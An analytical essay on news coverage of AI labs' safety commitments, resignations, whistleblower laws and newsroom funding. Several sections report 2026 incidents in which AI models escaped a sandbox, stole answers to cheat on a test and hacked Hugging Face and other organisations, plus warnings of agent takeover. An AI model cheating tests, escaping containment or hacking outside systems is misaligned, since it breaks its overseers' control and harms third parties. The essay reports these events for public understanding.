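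In its December 2025 revision, xAI (2025) kept both limits and stated that the framework complied with California's new law. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 has neither limit. xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", based on all the available evidence. The new version does add harmful manipulation to the main risks and require a full assessment at least once a year. But California requires labs to follow their own frameworks, and an official could enforce a numerical limit much more easily than a promise to judge whether risks are acceptable.

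Four months earlier, TIME reported in an exclusive that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, which set off a long public argument. Comparing xAI's two frameworks shows that it withdrew its limits, but that change seems to have drawn much less attention. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a promise to stop building dangerous AI matters far more than a score on one honesty test. Anthropic also gave reporters an executive to quote and a detailed policy to compare with the old one.

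### Can a lab avoid these stories by promising little?

Labs can, to some extent, avoid stories about broken safety commitments by not making any. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments and, as of late 2025, had published no framework, so nobody could accuse them of breaking one. Lack of media interest doesn't explain the absence of such stories about DeepSeek, which was second only to ChatGPT in Carma's ranking of AI products in the news in 2025. Carma's summary mentions bans and geopolitical scrutiny, not broken promises.

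Some of the clearest unmet commitments on record also get little attention, appearing mostly in trackers and academic papers. In these cases, companies promised a document by a date and did not produce it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories. One of the three, Zhipu, was among the original 16 signatories, so the deadline of early 2025 plainly applied to it. Mistral, Samsung and IBM were also original signatories, and they are missing from METR's list of companies with frameworks.

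xAI shows that a weak set of promises doesn't buy gentle coverage. Its average story was the most damaging of any lab's, but reporters had more to say about Grok's behaviour and Musk's opinions than about xAI's commitments.

Labs still have a reason to keep their promises vague, and new laws may strengthen it. The Midas Project pointed out that shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to comply with it and kept its detailed promises in the voluntary RSP. Reporters can partly make up for this by asking every lab the same questions at each launch and naming those that have promised nothing. xAI now says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes a detailed model card for each frontier model, which reporters can check.

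## Did the reporting change what companies and legislators did?

Vox's reporting almost certainly changed how OpenAI treated former employees. In May 2024, within a week of Vox's first story about its exit agreement, OpenAI stopped threatening to take away their shares and let most of them criticise the company. The evidence for other effects is weaker. The labs' biggest safety measures of 2026 followed hacks by their own models, and those hacks were also what politicians in Washington mostly talked about.

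A news story deserves credit for a change if the change came after the story, the people who made the change cited the story, and nothing else explains the change equally well. This rule will miss some real effects, because companies rarely admit that an article influenced them. But a looser rule would credit reporters with changes that merely followed a big story.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Vox published its story on Friday 17 May 2024, and Altman responded on X the next day. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity", in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Kahn reported that Altman also called himself "genuinely embarrassed" and invited worried former employees to contact him so that OpenAI could change their paperwork. Under that offer, former employees would have had to approach Altman before criticising OpenAI.

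OpenAI went much further on 23 May, the day after Vox published the leaked documents. In a message that Bloomberg reviewed, it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork, and it released former staff from the clause unless they had negotiated a "mutual" one, in which the company also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg wrote that the release covered a majority of past employees, but gave no number. Jason Kwon apologised for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us".

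This case meets every part of the rule. The change came six days after the first story, Altman had responded to that story in public, and no accident or new law explains the change better. In its defence, OpenAI says it was already fixing the problem, and Kwon said the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier. That could explain why OpenAI changed the form for people leaving in future, but it explains much less well why OpenAI also released people who had already signed, and did so that week.

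Staff pressure also mattered, but Vox's report helped create it. Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns since the Vox report came out. Six months earlier, a staff revolt had forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back, so the company's leaders knew that unhappy employees could force them to reverse a decision.

The fix was also cheap, since by its own account OpenAI was giving up a threat it had never carried out.

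### Stories that changed little

The compute pledge is the opposite case. Keeping it would have been expensive, and OpenAI had already closed the Superalignment team when Fortune reported the shortfall. The story reached the five senators who questioned Altman, but OpenAI answered them by widening the pledge, which weakened it. That was the only visible change, since nobody has reported that alignment research received more compute as a result.

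After the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hurried its tests of GPT-4o, the company said it would allow more time in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3. OpenAI responded to The Intercept's story about its deleted ban on military uses with a statement, but did not restore the ban. Google published its missing model card a week after Fortune wrote about it. Google had told Fortune before the article ran that a report was coming, though reporters' questions may have led it to publish sooner.

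OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, 11 days after Jan Leike's thread and a week after Fortune's compute story. The committee, which included Altman, had 90 days to review the company's safety processes. The timing suggests that the reporting may have contributed, but nothing public shows that it did. When OpenAI announced the committee, it also said it had begun training its next frontier model, which is an ordinary reason to review safety. Losing both leaders of the Superalignment team would also have worried the board even without press coverage.

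Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board and safety committee on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Christiano as expecting that without better alignment "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence. Companies don't normally find and approve a director overnight, so despite the timing, the appointment probably wasn't a response to Coxon's resignation.

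### The training pauses of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that the models broke out of their sandbox and stole the answers to a test they were trying to cheat on. They were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed. The news led Anthropic to check its own records, and it found that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April.

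Both companies then paused some work, but accounts differ on what they paused. The Associated Press reported in a story on PBS that they paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. Nolan wrote in Fortune that they had taken steps to pause training while they investigated. Both accounts could be right, since Time reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training. But pausing the kind of test that went wrong is a much smaller step than pausing training, so people who read only one of these articles could get quite different ideas of how the companies responded.

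The hacks are the best explanation for the pauses. Hugging Face and the labs disclosed the hacks themselves, so reporters didn't uncover something the companies had hidden. Nolan also attributed the pauses partly to concern among staff, more than a thousand of whom had signed the July letter on slowing automated AI development. That is plausible, but the letter came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so some of the pressure from staff was a result of the hack. Coxon's post came after the pauses had begun, so it can't have caused them.

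The planned stock offerings could have encouraged either caution or speed, because a company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid another hack but also wants an impressive new model to show investors. OpenAI began training a model more powerful than Astra on 28 August, so its pause was either short or partial.

### Access for outside evaluators

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic said it had hired METR to investigate its models' break-ins (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

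Reporters had covered the lack of such access for years, including the short time that outside testers got with o3, and this probably made the arrangements easier to argue for. The more immediate cause was again the hacks, which were the subject of METR's first assignment. The labs had also discussed outside checks earlier in the year, when Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and independent checks may reassure investors. With so many possible causes, the press deserves at most a small share of the credit.

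### Laws and bills

The departures left a clearer mark on proposals to protect whistleblowers than on the rest of AI law.

| Bill | Status | Connection to departures or reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Older than the best-known resignations, but former OpenAI staff supported it |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Protects some employees who report catastrophic risks |
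| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | No direct connection established |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025 | Its sponsor had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements |
| Federal AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in July 2026 | Its sponsor cited a model that had "gone rogue" |
| Federal Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced in September 2026 | Its sponsor cited "frightening" stories about loss of control |

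Congress's current term ends on 3 January 2027, and any federal bill that has not passed by then will lapse.

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before Leike resigned and Vox published the exit terms, so the reporting can't have prompted the bill. It did help make two of the bill's supporters well known. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 that August, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders published a letter supporting it, writing that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for.

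Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. The law's opening findings credit the group's recommendations, so the experts' influence on the law is better documented than that of any news story.

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't. If a lab's framework promises a certain test before each release and the lab releases a model without running it, the lab may now be violating state law. If the lab also claims to have run the test, it may have broken the ban on false statements as well.

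SB 53 penalizes labs that don't meet the commitments in their frameworks, but a lab can still withdraw a commitment before breaking it. If the change is material, the lab must publish the revised framework within 30 days and give its reasons. Making a material change quietly could now be illegal in California.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are the part of the law that most resembles what former employees demanded. Developers may not use contracts to stop certain employees from telling the authorities about catastrophic dangers, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The 2024 letter on the right to warn had asked for such a channel, and Vox had shown how restrictive an AI company's contracts could be. The resemblance is good evidence of influence but not proof, since whistleblower laws in other industries contain similar rules. The protections cover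 only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so someone like Coxon, who trained models, might not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act is harder to link to the reporting. Its main duties closely resemble those in SB 53, and companies had already promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit. A sponsor's memo or speech citing a particular resignation would be much stronger evidence of a link than the similarity of subject.

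The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has the most direct connection to OpenAI's former staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it nine months after he wrote to Altman about the company's agreements. The bill would protect people who report a serious danger from AI to public safety, and employers could not make them sign those rights away. The 2024 letter had criticized ordinary protections for covering mainly illegal acts. Here, though, the insiders deserve more credit than the press. The Washington Post got their SEC complaint from Grassley's office, so Grassley knew about it before the newspaper's readers did.

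### What the sponsors of the 2026 bills cited

The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal officials order a company to shut down a model that put human life or the economy at risk. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported the proposal two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor, called it a response to the problem of a model "that has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". Six members of the House also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models.

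According to Reuters, Senator Mark Warner had proposed before OpenAI's disclosure that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. Afterwards, he said the hack was "precisely why" such testing was needed. A reader who saw only the second statement could easily think the hack had prompted the proposal.

Coverage also linked Coxon's post to political action that had begun earlier or concerned a different event. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the political response as immediate and counted Senator Bernie Sanders's effort to pause AI development as part of it. But Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence earlier in September, before Coxon resigned. Newton also reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation two days after the post, but it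 concerned the July attack on Hugging Face. Members of Congress had been demanding action over that attack since at least August, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

Sanders referred to news coverage when he said that "nearly every day, there is a frightening new story" about technology companies losing control of what they build. This is some evidence that press reports shaped the argument for the bill, but the stories he described were about models escaping, not about broken commitments or staff who quit. They also covered events that the labs had made public themselves.

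### Attention after Jacob Coxon's post

Coxon's resignation has attracted far more attention than any other from an AI lab. Axios counted more than 110 million views of his post on 9 September 2026, and Newton put the figure at 159 million a day later. Evan Hubinger's reply had another 41 million. By comparison, Lichtenberg wrote, Leike's post of May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's letter of February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours.

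X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can account for several views, so Lichtenberg was wrong when he later described the number as "over 100 million accounts". Views don't show whether people read the post or believed it. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by how X counts views.

Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, according to the AI researcher Lambert (2026) in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. Lambert suspected that Coxon had also told advocacy groups, which would be normal practice, but thought nobody involved expected the post to spread so far. That seems right, since an exclusive in a big newspaper doesn't usually bring 100 million views.

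A lot else happened that week. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned a day earlier that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast on the day of the post. OpenAI had just announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and people were still talking about the attack on Hugging Face. Then Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Axios wrote that this made the warning "vastly more explosive", and Hubinger's support is the most obvious difference from Leike's case.

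The public was also more hostile to the industry than it had been in 2024. Lichtenberg cited a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already disliked AI companies for those reasons may have been more willing to believe the companies were reckless.

Lichtenberg also raised a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, which makes others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If one began in September, the number of views is evidence of how the post spread but not of whether Coxon was right.

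The attention changed what some powerful people said. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. On 12 September Dario Amodei said the industry should slow down, warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) said this came only days after two former Anthropic researchers had voiced their concerns. But Pachocki had said before Coxon's post that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, so the idea was already circulating among the labs' leaders. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) said the chief executives' statements then drew still more attention, which means the companies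 themselves caused some of the September surge.

Earlier research suggests that such attention may not last. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The study came out ten months before Coxon's post and the hacks that preceded it, so opinion may have shifted since.

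Investors, at least, still backed Anthropic. On 18 November, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the risks the company was taking. Anthropic went public the next day and raised more than $81 billion, the most of any company in history, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

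## Which criticisms of this coverage hold up?

The stronger criticisms of this coverage are that reporters repeat odds of extinction without asking what they are based on, and that newsrooms are slow to disclose their funders. Some critics also say that reporters make AI companies' products sound all-powerful, and others say that people who fear AI pay reporters to attack those companies. Neither charge fits most of the stories about broken commitments.

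### Alarm as free advertising

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) accused the press of falsely telling the public that software was about to kill everyone. Bode argued that such talk helps companies exaggerate what their products can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect them from competition, and lets news outlets chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful.

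In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) calls this "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power. Jones complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". AI enthusiasts also object to the alarm. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, blames the alarm on lobbyists, politicians and companies that hope to gain from regulation.

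Jones is right about the numbers. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction was an informed guess. A reporter can ask what would have to happen before extinction, and what evidence would lower the estimate.

But both writers overstate their case. Jones lists loss of control among the fears that have not come to pass, even though OpenAI's models had escaped and hacked Hugging Face three months earlier. Bode describes Coxon's main fear as software that has "gone sentient", but Coxon had warned about AI that improves itself, which wouldn't need to be conscious to be dangerous.

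The criticism that this coverage works as advertising for the labs also fits some stories much better than others. A prediction of extinction may flatter a company by implying that its product is immensely powerful. Stories about refused requests for chips, a single week of safety testing or a threatening exit agreement don't seem to do the same, and OpenAI responded to them with silence, denials and an apology.

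Research on AI news in general supports the complaint about advertising more than the one about alarm. In *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine*, Nielsen (2024) wrote that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take claims about the technology at face value. The essay, first published by the Reuters Institute as *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The studies predate the hacks and resignations of 2026, so the tone of coverage may have changed.

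Reporters can also exaggerate through their choice of words. AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a checklist drawn from more than 50 articles, warns against attributing agency to AI tools. By that standard, "rogue" is a doubtful word for the models that hacked Hugging Face, because they were trying to cheat on a test. Some outlets have challenged the industry's claims at length, including MIT Technology Review in a package of articles described in Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction*.

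In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) argued that apocalyptic warnings terrorise the public. Tenbarge reported receiving many messages from anxious people after sharing a sceptical thread about Coxon. Those messages show that some people were frightened, but not how many.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi measured the effect of such news in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. So the coverage probably raises alarm, though reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from following a week of news about Coxon.

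### Former employees with something to gain

OpenAI's defenders have long questioned its critics' motives. Chris Lehane, who advised Sam Altman after the board fired him in 2023, has insisted that the firing was a coup by effective altruists, a movement that includes many people worried about AI. Sceptics of AI risk question motives too. Bode wrote that Coxon had worked at Anthropic only very briefly and spoke up only after making "a small fortune".

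The best reply is that people with no obvious grievance have said similar things. Lichtenberg reported that Joe Benton, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, and they would be unlikely to join a campaign by disgruntled former staff. Bode could answer that they have shares in companies that benefit from seeming powerful, but if that disqualified them, almost nobody who knows how a lab works would count as a fair witness.

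A source's motive matters less when reporters can check the claim against other evidence. Vox had the contracts, so its story about OpenAI's exit agreements would have been just as strong if every former employee who helped had hated the company. The claim that GPT-4o's testing took a week is nearly as well supported, since an employee who defended the work confirmed it.

This criticism applies more to the reported figure for the Superalignment team's share of compute, because that figure relies on accounts from people close to the team. Readers can be confident that the shortfall was large, but less confident of the exact number.

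Coxon's short time at Anthropic is a better reason for caution than his money, and inflated job titles make such limits harder to see.

### Grants from people worried about AI

In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that places journalists in newsrooms and pays them, had funded the reporter's fellowship. One of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, which NBC's story mentioned. After the complaint, NBC quietly added a disclosure.

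NBC should have disclosed the link from the start, because the institute was a party to the dispute. But the link was weaker than it sounds. Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, and less than 1% of that ($150,000) came from the institute. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes the money as support for grants to established journalists, not for the fellowships. The money could still have freed up other funds for the fellowships, but that is a weak reason to doubt the story, and Tani mentions no factual error that OpenAI identified.

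A bigger issue is that Coefficient Giving has provided 89% of Tarbell's money. Coefficient Giving's founder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic and signed a 2023 statement calling AI extinction risk a global priority. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* argued that such donors were paying to insert reporters who would amplify their concerns. The paper returned to the subject in September 2026 with Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, which focused on ties to Anthropic.

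Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media said the fellows worked under those outlets' editors. Tani noted that fellows had written critically about both OpenAI and Anthropic, but still thought editors should hesitate before hosting journalists paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor, where Tani works, had ended a fellow's placement after several weeks without publishing any of their work.

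A funder can influence the news by paying for more reporters on one subject, even if it never interferes with an article. Tarbell is open about wanting this. In its fundraising appeal on Manifund, it said every major newsroom should have a team that understands the "societal-scale risks" of advanced AI. Foundations often pay for journalism on subjects they care about. They have given $11 billion to nonprofit news organisations since 2009, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

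Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the newsletter that ran the headline "Google breaks its promises" about the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The headline overstated the evidence, but many other outlets have run overstated headlines, so this one is weak evidence that the funding caused the overstatement. Readers can also take Transformer's outlook into account, because its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) names its main funder and sets out its core views on AI. The policy also bars staff from owning shares in companies they cover.

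Tarbell's grants are growing. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that Tarbell has pledged that amount for AI journalism by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) lists the first two grants, both for work at NPR: $480,000 for a podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for a desk covering power and influence. Tarbell's earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000. A newsroom may be more reluctant to annoy a funder when it could lose nearly $500,000 rather than $20,000.

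The newest dispute is about a writer's funding from an Anthropic shareholder. The New York Times hired Jasmine Sun as an opinion writer in November 2026 and published Sun's essay about Anthropic's employees on the day the company priced its shares. Earlier that year, Sun had received $50,000 from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation whose Anthropic shares were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The essay did not disclose this, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a report by the American site ZeroHedge. Omidyar said its resident journalists had full editorial independence, and the article notes there is no direct evidence of interference.

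Readers should still have been told, especially on that day. The Guardian, which Omidyar also funds, added a disclosure about the Anthropic shares to its website. BizPac Review's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026) quotes the disclosure, which did not give the size of the stake.

### Money from the labs, and lawsuits against them

AI companies fund journalism as well. Tofel (2026) reports in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, sees the money as public relations that may help OpenAI fend off regulation. An OpenAI executive, however, said in Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) that the partnerships show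 the technology "can benefit society".

Publishers also sell labs the right to use their articles. Condé Nast, which owns the New Yorker, has such an agreement with OpenAI, and the magazine disclosed it. Other publishers have sued OpenAI, which gives them a financial reason to want it to look bad. Engadget's *OpenAI and Microsoft are funding $10 million in grants for AI-powered journalism* lists the New York Times and The Intercept among them.

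These links have not prevented critical stories, and readers can check much of what the outlets published:

| Outlet | Financial link | Critical story | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Yorker | Its owner has a deal with OpenAI | Altman's honesty and OpenAI's broken assurances | OpenAI's replies, printed beside the claims |
| Philadelphia Inquirer | Grant from OpenAI and Microsoft | Coxon's accusation against OpenAI and Anthropic | Coxon's post |
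| New York Times | Has sued OpenAI | Former staff call OpenAI reckless | The signed letter, but not private conversations with Altman |
| The Intercept | Has sued OpenAI | The deleted ban on military uses | Both versions of the policy |

The New Yorker's article is the best evidence that a licensing deal need not soften coverage, since it was one of the most damaging published about OpenAI. But it can't show whether deals soften coverage elsewhere, because nobody outside a newsroom sees the stories its editors decide not to pursue. *Lawsuit or License?* by CJR (2025) introduces a public tracker of deals and lawsuits, so readers can at least look up whether an outlet has signed a deal or sued.

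Tofel sensibly suggests that newsrooms building tools with an AI company's money should name the company, not just the organisation that passed the money on. The same rule would have helped NBC, because readers would have learned very little about the Future of Life Institute from a note that mentioned only Tarbell.

### Does bad publicity discourage promises?

If reporters attack a lab over every rule it publishes, the lab may decide to publish fewer or vaguer rules. Holden Karnofsky came close to making this criticism when he described the pressure at Anthropic to find that its models were still below a danger threshold.

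The number of frameworks doesn't support the strong version of this argument. Most of the companies that had one by late 2025 had published or announced it in 2025, after many critical stories about OpenAI in 2024. Bad publicity clearly didn't stop the increase, though the deadline set at Seoul and the prospect of new laws probably explain much of it.

Reporters have not punished labs for every admission. Anthropic drew far less criticism for the lapses it disclosed under its first framework than for dropping its general promise to pause. This suggests that a lab risks more by withdrawing a big promise than by admitting a small failure.

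The argument is more convincing when it claims that coverage makes promises less precise. Anthropic replaced a firm promise with goals it calls non-binding, and xAI dropped its numerical limits. Competition and legal risk could explain both changes even without press coverage. Still, a vague promise is safer for a company's reputation, and reporters add to that advantage if they cover only the promises that are clear enough to break.

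### Personalities, follow-up and present harms

Bode thinks that the real story is corporate power and the collapse of public protections, and that Coxon distracted from it. Tenbarge names pollution, disinformation and AI-generated nude images as harms that continue while people argue about extinction. One man's resignation did get far more attention than xAI's decision to drop its limits on releasing a model. But critics also focus on personalities. Bode devotes several paragraphs to Coxon's praise for Donald Trump and complains that no journalist asked how Coxon had voted, a question that would have made the coverage even more personal.

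Resignations can also bring present harms into the news, as Zoë Hitzig's did with advertising in ChatGPT. The funders whom critics accuse of promoting fears of doomsday have also paid for plenty of reporting on ordinary problems. The Washington Examiner found Tarbell fellows writing about eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry and data centres' energy use.

Safety advocates complain that the press neglects their concerns. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an essay by a Tarbell staff member, argues that many outlets treat talk of human-level AI as mere marketing. It cites an estimate that about 20 journalists worldwide cover AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. Tarbell raises money to train AI journalists, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. Still, a shortage would help explain why reporters so rarely follow up on a lab's promises.

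Readers waited nearly two years for a figure after Fortune reported the compute shortfall. TIME's later questions to Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that follow-up can work.

Reporters could also follow up on promises about present harms. The White House commitments cover research on bias, discrimination and privacy, but the best-known stories about broken promises are mostly about catastrophic risks. Readers have heard much less about whether the companies did the research they promised on present harms.
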